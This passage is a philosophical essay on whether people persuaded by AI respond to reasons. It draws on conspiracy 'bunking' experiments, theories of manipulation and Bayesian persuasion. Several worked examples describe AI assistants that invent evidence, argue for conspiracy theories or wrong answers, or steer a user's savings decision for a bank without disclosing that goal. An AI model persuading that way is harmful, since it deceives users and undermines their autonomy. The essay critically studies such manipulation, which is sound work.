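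The AI does worse on honesty about conflicts of interest, because it was instructed to persuade her and hasn't told her so, though she can't see that either. Expert consensus is the one sign that should put her on guard, because experts reject most well-known conspiracy theories and she can find this out in a minute. Levy's defence is therefore more convincing when an AI misleads someone about an obscure matter, like the terms of a lease, than when it claims that the moon landings took place in a studio.

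In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) object that Levy makes it too easy to count as rational. People who believe that the earth is a few thousand years old know that many others disagree, so Levy has to explain why it is rational for them to give so much weight to their own preachers. Simpson and Handfield also use one of Levy's examples against the theory. Nineteenth-century explorers ignored indigenous people's advice about food, which could have saved their lives. The explorers trusted many others, including those who had taught them to navigate, but were too narrow in choosing whom to trust. Simpson and Handfield argue that to explain what the explorers did wrong, Levy would need the standards of critical thinking that the theory was meant to replace.

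Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replies that before people defer to a speaker, they automatically consider whether the speaker is competent, whether the speaker has an interest in misleading them, and how plausible the claim is. For example, the order of names on a ballot has a significant effect only on voters who have no other basis for choosing. Levy attributes people's mistakes to false beliefs about who is reliable, and holds that they are not to blame for those beliefs.

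The bunking experiments partly fit this picture. Participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, so they had little else to go on, and those who trusted AI more moved further, apparently because they were adjusting for how much they trusted the speaker. But this leaves open whether their level of trust was sensible, and Levy's defence depends on that. A user who has never heard of a chatbot making something up is like the traveller with the map, who had no reason to suspect a prank. If she has caught her own assistant inventing a reference and still takes its word, her trust is harder to defend.

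Levy also advises people who think they have found a flaw in expert testimony to assume, in most cases, that the error is theirs. This advice could be dangerous with an AI, because a user who regards her assistant as an expert might dismiss her own correct judgment that clause 14 can't exist. But Levy adds that nobody should overrule an expert without involving others who have expertise, and the user could follow that advice by showing the lease to a solicitor.

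### A user argued into a conspiracy theory

Suppose an assistant persuades two users that officials covered up the poisoning of a reservoir. Its main evidence is an invented memo. The first user has found the assistant reliable for a year and sees nothing odd in what it tells her. The second notices that the memo is dated two years before the agency that supposedly wrote it was created, but ignores the discrepancy. The accounts probably imply the following verdicts on the two users.

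| Account | User with no warning | User who ignored a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Rational | Irrational to believe in the memo, but may be rational in acting on that belief |
| *Inherited Irrationality* | Rational | Irrational in what she believes and in what she does about it |
| Lord | Rational, because the assistant's word was a real and sufficient reason | Irrational, because its word was no longer sufficient |
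| Wolf, on the strict reading | Not competent to judge this case | Not competent to judge this case |
| Wolf, on the moderate reading | Competent | Failed to use her competence, or lacks it |
| Levy | Rational, with the fault in her source | Loses the traveller's excuse, because she had grounds for suspicion |

The user who ignored the warning may still be excellent at following arguments. She saw at once what the memo would prove if genuine, and someone slower to see this would have been less persuaded. Skill at weighing evidence does not protect against a persuader who invents it, and can make a well-constructed lie more effective.

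Levy does not extend the traveller's excuse to everyone who professes a conspiracy theory. In the reply to Simpson and Handfield, Levy calls the testimony behind theories like QAnon, which alleges satanic child abuse at the highest levels of government, "laughably thin". Levy suspects that many people who profess such theories don't believe them and are only trying to annoy others, support their political side, or have fun.

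An AI's case need not look weak, because the AI can supply a dozen specific claims and an answer to every doubt. Insincerity also doesn't easily explain why ratings rose among people randomly assigned to bunking and fell among those assigned to debunking. The traveller's excuse may therefore apply better to people who came to a conspiracy theory through an AI than to many of the theory's existing followers.

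## Does it matter that the persuader picked the reasons in order to win?

A persuader's motive matters a great deal to whether the persuader acted wrongly, but much less to whether the listener responded to reasons. Suppose the bank that holds the user's savings also runs her assistant, and has trained it to keep customers from withdrawing money. The assistant tells her that the restaurant's lease is long and its margins are thin, but only because these points are likely to dissuade her. Both are true and relevant, and she drops the plan because of them.

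Three questions about this case are easy to confuse: whether the bank wronged her, whether she can weigh reasons, and whether she formed her new belief by weighing them. If she had dropped the plan because she liked the assistant's tone, the bank would be no less to blame, and she might still be able to weigh reasons, but she would not have done so here.

### Whether good reasons can manipulate

On a common view, the bank did not manipulate her, because it gave her reasons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often distinguish manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that the person authentically endorses her new beliefs. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as circumventing or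 weakening someone's capacity to reason. On their definition, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny. They also expect a rational persuader to be open about its goals, so it is not obvious whether the bank's assistant manipulated her or rationally persuaded her by their definitions.

In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues measured separately how often a Google model used manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. How often the model used the tactics did not consistently predict its success. So a persuader's conduct is a poor guide to what happened in the listener's mind.

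Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that a manipulator need not bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities. The opposing view is appealing partly for moral reasons, since if manipulation is wrong and rational persuasion is fine, it seems that nothing can be both.

Some manipulators work through their target's reasoning rather than bypassing it. Gorin imagines a politician who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The politician's plan depends on voters inferring that he shares their values. Other manipulators exploit a flaw in their target's reasoning. Suppose a doctor wants a 90-year-old patient to refuse an expensive treatment, so he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it instead of saying that 90% do, and she changes her mind because of the wording.

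But a manipulator doesn't need to exploit a flaw. The philosopher Claudia Mills observed that manipulators care only whether a reason works, and concluded that they pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin builds on her observation but points out that someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever those work better.

In one of Gorin's examples, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases. She would lose if she campaigned mainly on that, so she asks polling experts what voters want and adopts the most popular position on every other issue. She argues persuasively for these positions, wins, and begins aggressively carrying out climate policies that most of her supporters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular positions were the right ones. The voters heard good arguments for good policies and voted accordingly, yet Green seems to have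 manipulated them.

A defender of the common view could reply that Green misled voters about her priorities, and so interfered with their judgement about whom to trust. This reply is harder to apply to Gorin's other main example. Someone spends two months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to earn enough trust to tell you an enormous lie, but has to leave the country before telling it. The advice was honest throughout, and you had good reason to trust it. If you later read about the plot in the person's diary, you would still reasonably conclude that they had been manipulating you.

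### Influence that does not track reasons

Gorin proposes instead that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). In a later chapter, *Gamification, Manipulation, and Domination* (2022), Gorin specifies that a manipulator influences someone deliberately and without coercion, and meets at least one of four conditions.

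| Gorin's condition | An example from the savings case |
|---|---|
| The persuader believes the person lacks sufficient reason to do what the persuader wants | The bank thinks the restaurant is a good investment but talks her out of it anyway |
| The persuader believes she has sufficient reason, but acts from a different motive | The bank agrees that the restaurant is a bad risk but only wants to keep her deposit |
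| Her reason does motivate the persuader, who gets her to act for some other reason | A relative fears she will lose her money, but puts her off by saying that her former husband eats there |
| The persuader uses a method that does not reliably track reasons | The assistant flatters her until she agrees |

The condition about motives covers many people few of us would call manipulators, such as a financial adviser who gives excellent advice purely for the fee. One way to exclude her is to ask what she would have said if the facts had been different. If her clients pay her for being right, she would have recommended the restaurant if its accounts had been healthy, so her advice depends on the reasons even if her motives are selfish. The bank's assistant would have argued against the restaurant whatever its accounts showed.

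Developers can build the same indifference into a system by rewarding it for changing minds, or by choosing its replies for their predicted effect on the user, as in the 2025 study of British political issues. The quality of such a system's arguments depends on its listeners' standards. It will supply good reasons if those are what move people, but nothing in the reward discourages it from inventing reasons if invented ones work just as well. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), which describes an AI built for competitive debate, warns that optimising a system to change a judge's mind can conflict with accuracy and respect for autonomy.

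Gorin would not call the system itself a manipulator, because only agents capable of deliberate influence can manipulate. A glove may improve a chef's grip on a knife, but only the chef manipulates the knife. Likewise, the manipulators are the people who use an algorithm to influence others.

This works well for the bank, which knows what it wants, but less well for a developer who trains a general chatbot to be persuasive and has never heard of the restaurant. That developer has no belief about whether the user should invest, so only the condition about unreliable methods clearly fits. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* covers this case more easily because it describes manipulators as negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. A developer who rewards persuasion without checking how it works is negligent in this way.

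As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any account based on tracking reasons also has to specify which reasons. The user's financial interests count against the restaurant, while loyalty to her friend may count in favour, and an assistant could track her financial interests perfectly but ignore her loyalty.

### Leaving out the other side

Even a persuader who sincerely believes the conclusion can manipulate someone with sound arguments. Suppose an assistant with no stake in the matter judges that the restaurant is a bad investment. It knows that the friend's previous café made money for three years, but considers this irrelevant because the café had an unusually cheap lease. It doesn't mention the café because it expects the user to be impressed.

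In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) uses the term "rational manipulation" for cases where a persuader deliberately withholds accurate information in case it misleads the listener. The persuader wants to convince her of a claim and believes that it is true and justified, but knows she might count the information against it. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Rational manipulation differs from misleading someone with true statements because the persuader is trying to lead her to the truth.

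Breakey argues that picking reasons in order to win still wrongs the person being persuaded. She hasn't consented to it, and it would work less well if she knew, since people find a persuader more convincing when they think they are hearing the full case. It also disrespects her as a thinker, because the persuader decides which facts she can handle. And it interferes with her control of her own life, which even a better reasoner has no right to take over.

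The user's belief also becomes fragile. When her friend mentions the profitable café, she may go straight back to the plan, because nobody explained why the café doesn't matter. And if the assistant is wrong about the café, it has lost its best chance to find out, since she might have known that the new lease was just as cheap.

Breakey allows for many exceptions. People expect salespeople and politicians to give one side, and jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them. A persuader who is short of time may also concentrate on the strongest points, but this excuse is weaker in a long conversation. It seldom justifies leaving out the café when the persuader is an AI that writes long replies almost instantly.

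Expectations can also conflict. If your best friend sells cars, you might expect her to tell you about a car's faults even though her job is to sell it. Similarly, a user may think of her AI assistant as a friend while its operator thinks of it as a salesperson. In Breakey's view, rational manipulation is still possible when expectations are this unclear.

### Persuading people when it isn't one's place

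In *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, Mitchell and Douglas argue that persuasion can wrong someone even if it meets all their conditions for being rational. They list five things that can make influence wrong: it can interfere with a person's autonomy, lead her into a mistake, treat her as less than an equal, harm her, or come from someone who lacks the standing to influence her in that way. They regard these as reasons against an act, but ones that stronger reasons may outweigh.

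One of Mitchell and Douglas's examples is a politician who talks about jobs to conservative workers and about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group. Mills thought this acceptable because nobody can discuss everything at every event. Mitchell and Douglas object that the politician chooses topics to win votes and avoids others that the same audience may care about just as much.

In another example, Daphne has seen that a shop is closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it usually opens at this hour and that none of the customers he has met today mentioned a closure. Everything she says is true and would normally be good evidence. Charles reasons well from what he hears, and only Daphne is at fault.

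Standing matters most for an assistant that offers counter-arguments. Mitchell and Douglas imagine Bertha, who has just learned that she is pregnant and is unsure whether to have an abortion. Alice, an acquaintance, gives her excellent arguments for one choice without being asked. If Alice speaks too early, she makes it harder for Bertha to think the decision through for herself. If she waits until Bertha has decided, she implies that Bertha chose badly and may make her doubt her ability to make decisions.

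The user could have a similar complaint. Suppose she asks the assistant to help her write to her friend about the restaurant, and it starts arguing against the investment to check that her choice is autonomous. If she hasn't yet thought the plan through, the check may interfere with the autonomy it is supposed to protect. Mitchell and Douglas think unsolicited advice is more likely to be appropriate if the adviser presents it as a suggestion and fully acknowledges that the decision is the other person's.

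### A persuader who could have won either side

A persuader's power casts more doubt than its motives do on whether the listener is responding to reasons. Suppose the assistant could have talked the user into investing about as easily as it talked her out of it. The lease and the margins would have been the same either way, so the best explanation of why she now opposes the plan seems to be that the bank wanted her to.

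Some invented numbers make the argument clearer. The table shows the chance that she ends up rejecting the plan.

| | The restaurant is a bad risk | The restaurant is a good risk |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant argues against investing | 90% | 80% |
| The assistant argues for investing | 20% | 10% |

Switching the side the assistant argues for changes her chance of rejecting the plan by 70 percentage points, while changing the quality of the restaurant changes it by only 10. Knowing who paid for the assistant would therefore help predict her decision more than reading the lease would.

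The experiments in which an AI moved people about equally far toward and away from conspiracy theories are some evidence for this, although each direction was tested on a different group of people. The persuader may not need strong evidence, either. Mitchell and Douglas describe a study by Sander van der Linden and others in which people learned that 97% of climate experts accept human-caused climate change, but also saw a petition against it from 31,000 supposed scientists. The petition was much weaker evidence, yet on average it cancelled out the effect of the 97% figure on people's estimates of the scientific consensus.

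A good reply to the argument is that someone who responds to evidence ought to reach different conclusions when she hears different evidence. If the assistant described a ruinous lease in one conversation and twenty years of healthy profits in another, it would be alarming if she made the same decision after both. People also often learn from selective speakers. A barrister presents only the evidence for one side, and a primary school teacher may leave out the arguments of flat-earthers because they could mislead the class.

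But barristers and teachers work under constraints that may not apply to the assistant. A barrister faces an opponent who selects evidence for the other side, so the verdict can depend on the strength of the case. Without a defence, a conviction might mostly reflect the prosecutor's skill. A good teacher has no opponent but would change the lesson if the science changed.

The reply also assumes that the assistant would change her mind by giving her different evidence. If it could persuade her of either side by presenting the same facts in a different tone, she would not be responding to evidence. Marin's dieter is harder to classify, because the evidence that persuades her is real but she can't judge how strong it is.

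If the assistant can persuade the user of either side by changing the evidence it gives her, her belief has little connection with how good the restaurant is. But this doesn't show that she can't weigh reasons, or that she failed to weigh the ones she was given.

Whether the belief counts as responsive to reasons depends on how much we include in Fischer and Ravizza's "mechanism", the process that produced it. If the process is just her deliberation, different evidence would have led to a different result, so the belief is responsive. If the process includes an assistant told to argue against investing, a better restaurant would have made little difference, because the assistant would have found other arguments. The narrower description is right for judging her abilities, since the assistant is not part of her, but the wider one is better for judging whether her agreement is evidence about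 the restaurant.

Her dependence on the assistant may be objectionable even if it always tells her what she needs to know. Capasso argues in *Manipulation as Digital Invasion* (2022) that the power to manipulate people can limit their freedom even if whoever holds it is benevolent and never uses it. Capasso's remedy is public control, including ways for people to contest what technology companies do. On this view, the user would have a complaint against the bank however well she reasons.

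### Whether a steered choice is her own

A person can reason well and still make a choice that doesn't seem to be her own. Gorin recounts Alfred Mele's case of Beth, an academic whose dean wants her to work harder. The dean hires psychologists who brainwash her, giving her the motives of a highly productive scholar and removing the values that held her back. Suppose Beth now responds to reasons very well. She would drop a weak project or leave work for a family emergency. Even so, many people would hesitate to call her new devotion to work her own.

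Fischer requires that a mechanism be the person's own. This offers an explanation, because Beth has not taken responsibility for the way she now makes decisions. But the psychologists could presumably have implanted that attitude too, and Fischer would then have to explain why it doesn't count.

The psychologists changed Beth's values without involving her reasoning, whereas the assistant changed the user's beliefs about a restaurant, and she decided what to do using the values she already had. Before and after the conversation, she wanted her savings to be safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes the wholesale reprogramming of a mind from everyday tactics such as guilt trips, and notes that few philosophers have studied how the two relate. An assistant that spent a year teaching the user to value money above her friends would be closer to Beth's dean.

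It is also unclear how much a manipulator's presence matters. If a brain disease had changed Beth overnight in the same way, her new motives would seem no more her own, although nobody had manipulated her. De Marco and Cyr's *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes cases involving natural forces as the typical problem for theories that focus on the manipulator. The main rival theories focus on whether the change bypassed the person's capacities.

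Suppose the user in the savings case had never spoken to the assistant but had happened to read a few articles that made the same points about the restaurant. Her decision to keep her money would be her own, even though she had seen only one side. If a bank chose those points on purpose, she can resent the bank, but it is hard to see why the decision would be any less hers.

One difference is that the assistant can adapt. If she had found a mistake in one of the articles, no new article would have replaced it, whereas the assistant would have tried another argument. Fischer's example of the driver with faulty steering suggests that this need not matter, since a fault that never takes effect doesn't stop the driver from guiding the car. Likewise, if the user agrees as soon as she understands the lease, the arguments the assistant held in reserve played no part in her decision. But if she rejects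 nine arguments for good reasons and gives in to the tenth because she is tired, the assistant's persistence is the main reason she agreed.

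## Should a person discount arguments from a much stronger persuader?

A person should discount a persuader's arguments when they would be almost as convincing if the conclusion were false. Suppose the user thinks the restaurant is equally likely to be a good or a bad investment, and her bank pays a human adviser to argue that it is bad. He can make a convincing case against 90% of bad investments and 60% of good ones. If his case convinces her, she should raise her probability that it is a bad one only from 50% to 60%, because out of 100 bad and 100 good investments, he could make a convincing case against 150, of which 90 would be bad.

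Then the bank replaces the adviser with an AI that can make a convincing case against 99% of bad investments and 97% of good ones. The AI's case may impress her more than the adviser's did, but it should raise the probability that the investment is bad only from 50% to 50.5%.

A convincing case from a highly skilled AI can still be strong evidence. If the AI could make a convincing case against 99% of bad investments but only 10% of good ones, its case should raise the probability that the restaurant is a bad investment from 50% to 91%. It also matters why the AI is arguing against the restaurant. The bank's AI would have done so whatever the accounts showed. Another AI might study the accounts first and then argue for the side it thinks is right. The table shows how much a convincing case from each AI should change the probability, using invented numbers and starting from even odds.

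| Persuader | Makes a convincing case against a bad investment | Makes a convincing case against a good one | Probability that the investment is bad, after a convincing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser told to argue against | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| AI told to argue against | 99% | 97% | 50.5% |
| Equally skilled AI that chooses its side and is right nine times in ten | 89% | 10% | 90% |
| AI equally likely to be either kind | 94% | 53% | 64% |

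Users seldom know what instructions their assistant has, so the last row is probably closest to their situation. Finding out who decided which side the assistant would argue would help them more than hearing its argument again.

### What a person can expect from evidence

A rational person cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower her confidence in a claim on average. If she expects to be more confident tomorrow because of what she will learn, she already has reason to be more confident today. So her current confidence must equal the average of the confidence levels she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

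The human adviser's case follows this rule. Before he speaks, the user should expect a 75% chance that he will convince her, which would raise her confidence that the investment is bad from 50% to 60%. He fails four times as often when arguing against good investments as when arguing against bad ones, so the 25% chance that he fails should come with a drop to 20%. Her average confidence afterward is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, the same as before he speaks.

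Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows that a persuader can benefit even when the listener follows this rule perfectly. In their example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict if that estimate reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses what to investigate but has to report the result honestly. If he chose an investigation that always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants.

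The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people. She knows that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her average estimate of the chance of guilt across all 100 defendants is still 30%, because she thinks each of the 60 has a 50% chance of being guilty and is certain that the other 40 are innocent.

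So a persuader can change many people's decisions without fooling anyone. But the judge knows how the prosecutor chose the investigation, and the prosecutor cannot hide the result. People who talk to an AI usually have neither protection.

In the bunking experiments, average belief started at about 55 and ended near 69 or near 43, depending on which side the AI took. These near-equal shifts up and down do not by themselves break the rule, because participants did not know which side they would hear and the two outcomes average out to roughly where they began.

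Someone who took the AI for an honest informant could have moved this way. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, the average shifts fit a person who expected the AI to argue for a true theory about 59% of the time and for a false one about 33% of the time. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the bunking study, reports that participants placed both AIs near the middle of a scale from unbiased to biased, which is consistent with this fairly modest trust.

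But the researchers had chosen the AI's side at random, so it was as likely to argue for a false theory as for a true one. If participants took the AI's side as even modest evidence for a theory, they trusted it too much, but they may still have weighed its arguments correctly.

The rule is more demanding when a person knows beforehand which side she will hear. Suppose the user is 80% sure that she should withdraw money to invest, and knows that the bank's assistant argues against every withdrawal and usually leaves people about 30 points less sure. If she thinks such a drop would be justified, she should already be only about 50% sure. If she thinks it wouldn't be, she has a reason to lower her confidence by less than the conversation inclines her to.

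However, the rule limits what she can expect, and an argument can still surprise her. Debunking worked even on participants who knew the AI would try to change their minds, perhaps because they had expected a weak case and heard a strong one.

### When persuasive arguments stop being evidence

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (Deller, 2026) extends this kind of doubt to arguments in general. Deller expects AI to become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes without becoming reliably truthful, and argues that this would give people an undercutting defeater for beliefs they form through argument. An undercutting defeater is information that weakens the link between evidence and conclusion without showing the conclusion to be false. If the user learns that the bank told her assistant what to argue, she loses a reason for thinking the restaurant a bad investment, without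 learning that it is a good one.

In *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, McKenna (2026) sets out Deller's reasoning. Developers can train AI to persuade because people can tell when an argument has persuaded them. Training it to be truthful is harder because people increasingly lack the knowledge to check what it tells them. Persuasive arguments that are false or badly supported will therefore accumulate until a persuasive argument is no longer likely to be a good one. Beliefs based on AI-generated arguments would then not be knowledge, even when they happened to be true.

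Deller compares this to testing diamonds. Jewellers could identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat until manufacturers began mass-producing moissanite, a gem that passes the same test. A jeweller can be 99% sure that a stone that passes is a diamond if one in a hundred such stones is moissanite, but only 50% sure if half of them are, even though the test and the stone are the same.

Deller's argument differs from the traditional sceptical worry that any belief might be mistaken. Fake diamonds were always possible, but the test became unreliable only when there were many of them. Likewise, the argument holds only if bad arguments make up a large share of the persuasive ones, which is an empirical prediction that could be wrong.

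People seem to respond when they learn that a source has misled them. After the bunking conversations, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had deceived them and gave them a second AI conversation that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below its level before the bunking. Learning that the AI was unreliable should only have returned belief to that earlier level. The further drop suggests that participants also responded to evidence in the correction, although the experiment did not test the effects of the disclosure and the correction separately.

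### Declining to follow an argument

Some people refuse to follow arguments that are persuasive but unreliable. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013, Alexander (2019) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and finding it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This ended when he read other fringe historians, who each seemed to have overwhelming evidence but whose theories contradicted one another. For example, one traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, and another to a change in the Earth's orbit.

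Alexander concluded that it was sensible to accept what professional archaeologists believe and ignore arguments against it, however good they sound. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds "provides no evidence either way". In terms of the savings example, Alexander had discovered that fringe historians could make a convincing case for nearly anything.

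The mathematics supports a milder policy than the one Alexander describes, in which someone refuses to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right. Someone who gives a theory a 5% chance should still give it 5% after hearing a worthless argument for it. If true arguments are even somewhat more convincing than false ones, as with the human adviser, she should raise her estimate a little.

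The policy also protects whatever a person already believes. Many participants in the debunking experiments firmly believed conspiracy theories at the start, and they would have kept those beliefs if they had refused to accept any argument they couldn't refute. Alexander avoids this problem by deferring to professors, so the policy works only for people who have chosen the right authorities.

Alexander mostly reserves the policy for notoriously deceptive arguments in unfamiliar fields. He thinks people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become terrorists or believe in homeopathy, but he accepts that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

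Deller uses a similar dilemma to answer the objection that people are naturally on guard against deception. Either people still accept persuasive AI arguments, so their guard does not protect them, or they become so suspicious that they reject good arguments too. In both cases, they lose knowledge they could have gained from arguments. The dilemma is weaker if people can adjust how much they discount arguments, as people taking the quiz with a hidden persuader apparently did once they noticed the AI arguing for wrong answers.

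### Power and quantity

In *Sophistry on Steroids?* (2026), McKenna thinks people worry too much about how persuasive AI is and too little about how much of it there will be. The paper starts from evidence that AI was about as persuasive as humans, including a study of messages written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. McKenna argues that persuasion is hard because people look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, and that AI may therefore never be much better at it than humans.

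The premise that AI and humans are about equally persuasive no longer holds, at least for text conversations, because Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI out-persuaded even elite debaters. The prediction that AI might never do much better than humans now looks wrong too. But people are still far from helpless, since about half of a policy's initial opponents were not won over by the AI.

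McKenna also sees no reason to trust AI-generated arguments less than human ones, unless AI is much less reliable. In the quiz, however, agreement with Claude was weaker evidence than agreement with a human, which is a reason for less trust that does not depend on how often AI makes mistakes. But McKenna set aside malicious uses of AI, and the quiz researchers made the persuaders argue for wrong answers about half the time.

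The point about quantity has better support, since the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write at roughly human length and speed.

McKenna considers the total number of arguments in circulation. Because AI can produce arguments on every side of a question at almost no cost, there will soon be far more than anyone can examine. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models, so they could influence which arguments people encounter. If the user reads fifty articles against investing in restaurants and two in favour, the difference might only mean that one side paid for more articles.

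McKenna therefore thinks Deller's conclusion doesn't depend on AI being more persuasive than humans. Moissanite made the diamond test unreliable because there was so much of it, and it only had to be good enough to pass. Similarly, AI arguments only have to be as persuasive as good human ones.

McKenna also asks why Deller's argument would not apply to intellectuals, who argue persuasively for conclusions that cannot all be true. Many of their arguments must be bad, yet we don't usually conclude that nobody can learn from them. McKenna thinks Deller's best reply is that human arguments are slow and hard to produce, so there are fewer bad ones. Another reply is that intellectuals criticise each other in public, so a reader can often find out which arguments survived the criticism. AI could strengthen that process if people used it to check arguments as often as to produce them.

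### When discounting is a mistake

A capable system may be persuasive largely because it is right. Boissin and colleagues attribute the success of AI debunking to the facts and evidence it provides, and suggest that a human expert who could gather the same facts and present them as calmly would do equally well. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes the finding that giving facts and evidence was the most effective strategy in the 2025 study of British political issues.

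In a reaction published by Science Media Centre España, an expert draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same research. The methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate, and the expert infers from this that AI persuades through volume and fluency rather than understanding. That inference goes further than the data, because most of the claims were still accurate. Stafford's optimism also needs qualifying, because an AI can offer what looks like evidence for a false claim.

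Bunking, or arguing for a conspiracy theory, had a weaker effect when the AI had to use accurate claims. This suggests that evidence favours the truth more when the AI cannot make it up. A user who knows that her assistant may use only accurate claims should therefore discount its arguments less.

She can also check claims for herself. If the assistant tells her that the landlord can end the lease with a month's notice, and she finds that clause in the lease, the assistant's persuasive skill no longer gives her reason to doubt that the clause exists. Some arguments don't depend on trust. If her friend's business plan shows monthly costs of £20,000 and income of £18,000, she can see that the restaurant will lose money under that plan.

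Checking a claim can show whether it is true, but not how much weight it deserves. Suppose there are 40 possible warning signs about a restaurant, and each one independently appears in 20% of bad investments and 5% of good ones. If the user picks one sign, looks for it and finds it, the probability that the restaurant is a bad investment should rise from 50% to 80%. Now suppose the assistant looks for all 40 and shows her just one of those it finds. It will find at least one in nearly every bad investment and in 87% of good ones, so even though the sign it shows her is real, the probability should rise only to about 53%.

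If the assistant would have listed every warning sign it found, a list with only one should reassure her, because a bad investment would typically have about eight. So she can learn a good deal from a one-sided persuader if she knows how it searched. She can also choose for herself what to check.

Discounting makes even less sense when an assistant argues against the interests of whoever controls it. If the bank's assistant tells her that the restaurant is a sound investment and that she should withdraw her savings, the bank's wish to keep her money does not easily explain the advice. An assistant's record can also justify trust, provided it comes from similar questions and instructions. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, gives an account of when deferring to AI is justified, but grants that the account is demanding in practice.

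Someone who discounts arguments must also do so evenly. If the user dismisses the case against the restaurant because "an AI can argue for anything", but accepts the same AI's case for it, she is only protecting her plan. Deller warns that persuasive AI could make such motivated reasoning worse, presumably because people could always get a good argument for what they already want to believe.

### When holding out is the responsive reaction

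Suppose two users are equally attached to the restaurant plan and hear the same case against it from the bank's assistant. Both know the bank built the assistant to keep deposits and that it talks almost everyone out of withdrawing. One abandons the plan because the case sounds strong. The other says she would have heard an equally strong case against any restaurant, and sticks with her plan until she has read the lease.

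The user who holds out is responding to a reason that the other has missed. Responding to reasons includes considering how the assistant chose its arguments, because that affects what they show. The user who gives way may have understood every point about the lease and the margins, but she has treated the case as strong evidence against this restaurant, even though the assistant could have made such a case against almost any restaurant.

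However, refusing to change one's mind does not always show responsiveness to reasons. A third user might also keep to her plan and give the same explanation, even after finding the ruinous clause in the lease herself. Her suspicion of the assistant is then irrelevant, because she no longer depends on its word.

It is also not enough to be suspicious whenever AI is involved. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) describes debates in which people were more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. That may often be wise, but a person who was equally suspicious of an honest assistant and the bank's assistant would trust the first too little or the second too much.

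An assistant might offer counter-arguments to check whether a user's choice is autonomous. To be open with her, it should tell her that it is highly persuasive and will argue against her plan whatever the plan's merits. But she then has good reason to give its arguments little weight, and the assistant may mistake her caution for an inability to respond to reasons.

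## What observations would separate responsiveness from susceptibility?

A responsive person and a susceptible one can react the same way to a good argument, so an observer has to change something and see whether the belief changes with it. The table lists five such changes and how each kind of person should react to each.

| What changes | A responsive person | A susceptible person |
|---|---|---|
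| The argument gets worse | Moves less | Moves as far as before |
| She learns that the evidence was false | Gives up what rested on it | Keeps the belief, or follows whoever corrects her |
| Months pass | Keeps the belief while she still has grounds for it | Keeps it until someone else pushes |
| Someone argues the other side equally well | Sides with the better case | Sides with the smoother or the latest speaker |
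| Someone asks questions and offers no argument | Becomes less sure where her grounds are thin | Becomes less sure of whatever the questions are about |

Researchers have tried all five in some form, though mostly by comparing group averages, which don't show how any one person would respond.

### Better and worse arguments

The usual way of varying argument quality comes from the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. Researchers first ask some people to think about messages and record their thoughts. They call a message strong if those thoughts are mostly favourable and weak if they are mostly unfavourable. Then they give half of a new group a strong message and the other half a weak one. If the strong message persuades much more than the weak one, people in the new group were presumably thinking about the arguments.

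Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments, endorsed by sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The quality of the arguments had more effect on students who had a reason to care about the product, and the endorser had more effect on the others. So the same person might look susceptible in a paid survey about a policy she has never considered, and responsive when her own savings are at stake.

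*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) reports an objection by O'Keefe. If a strong and a weak message persuaded careful listeners equally, researchers would not count this against the theory. Presumably they would decide that they had mislabelled the messages. The method can therefore show that listeners react as other thoughtful people do, but not that those people recognise good reasons.

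According to *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, these experiments also confuse how strong an argument is with how favourable its claims are. The same confusion could arise with the savings user. Suppose she drops the restaurant plan when she hears that she could lose her home, but not when she hears that the awning is green. She may have seen that only the first claim counts against the plan, or she may react to any frightening claim, however little supports it.

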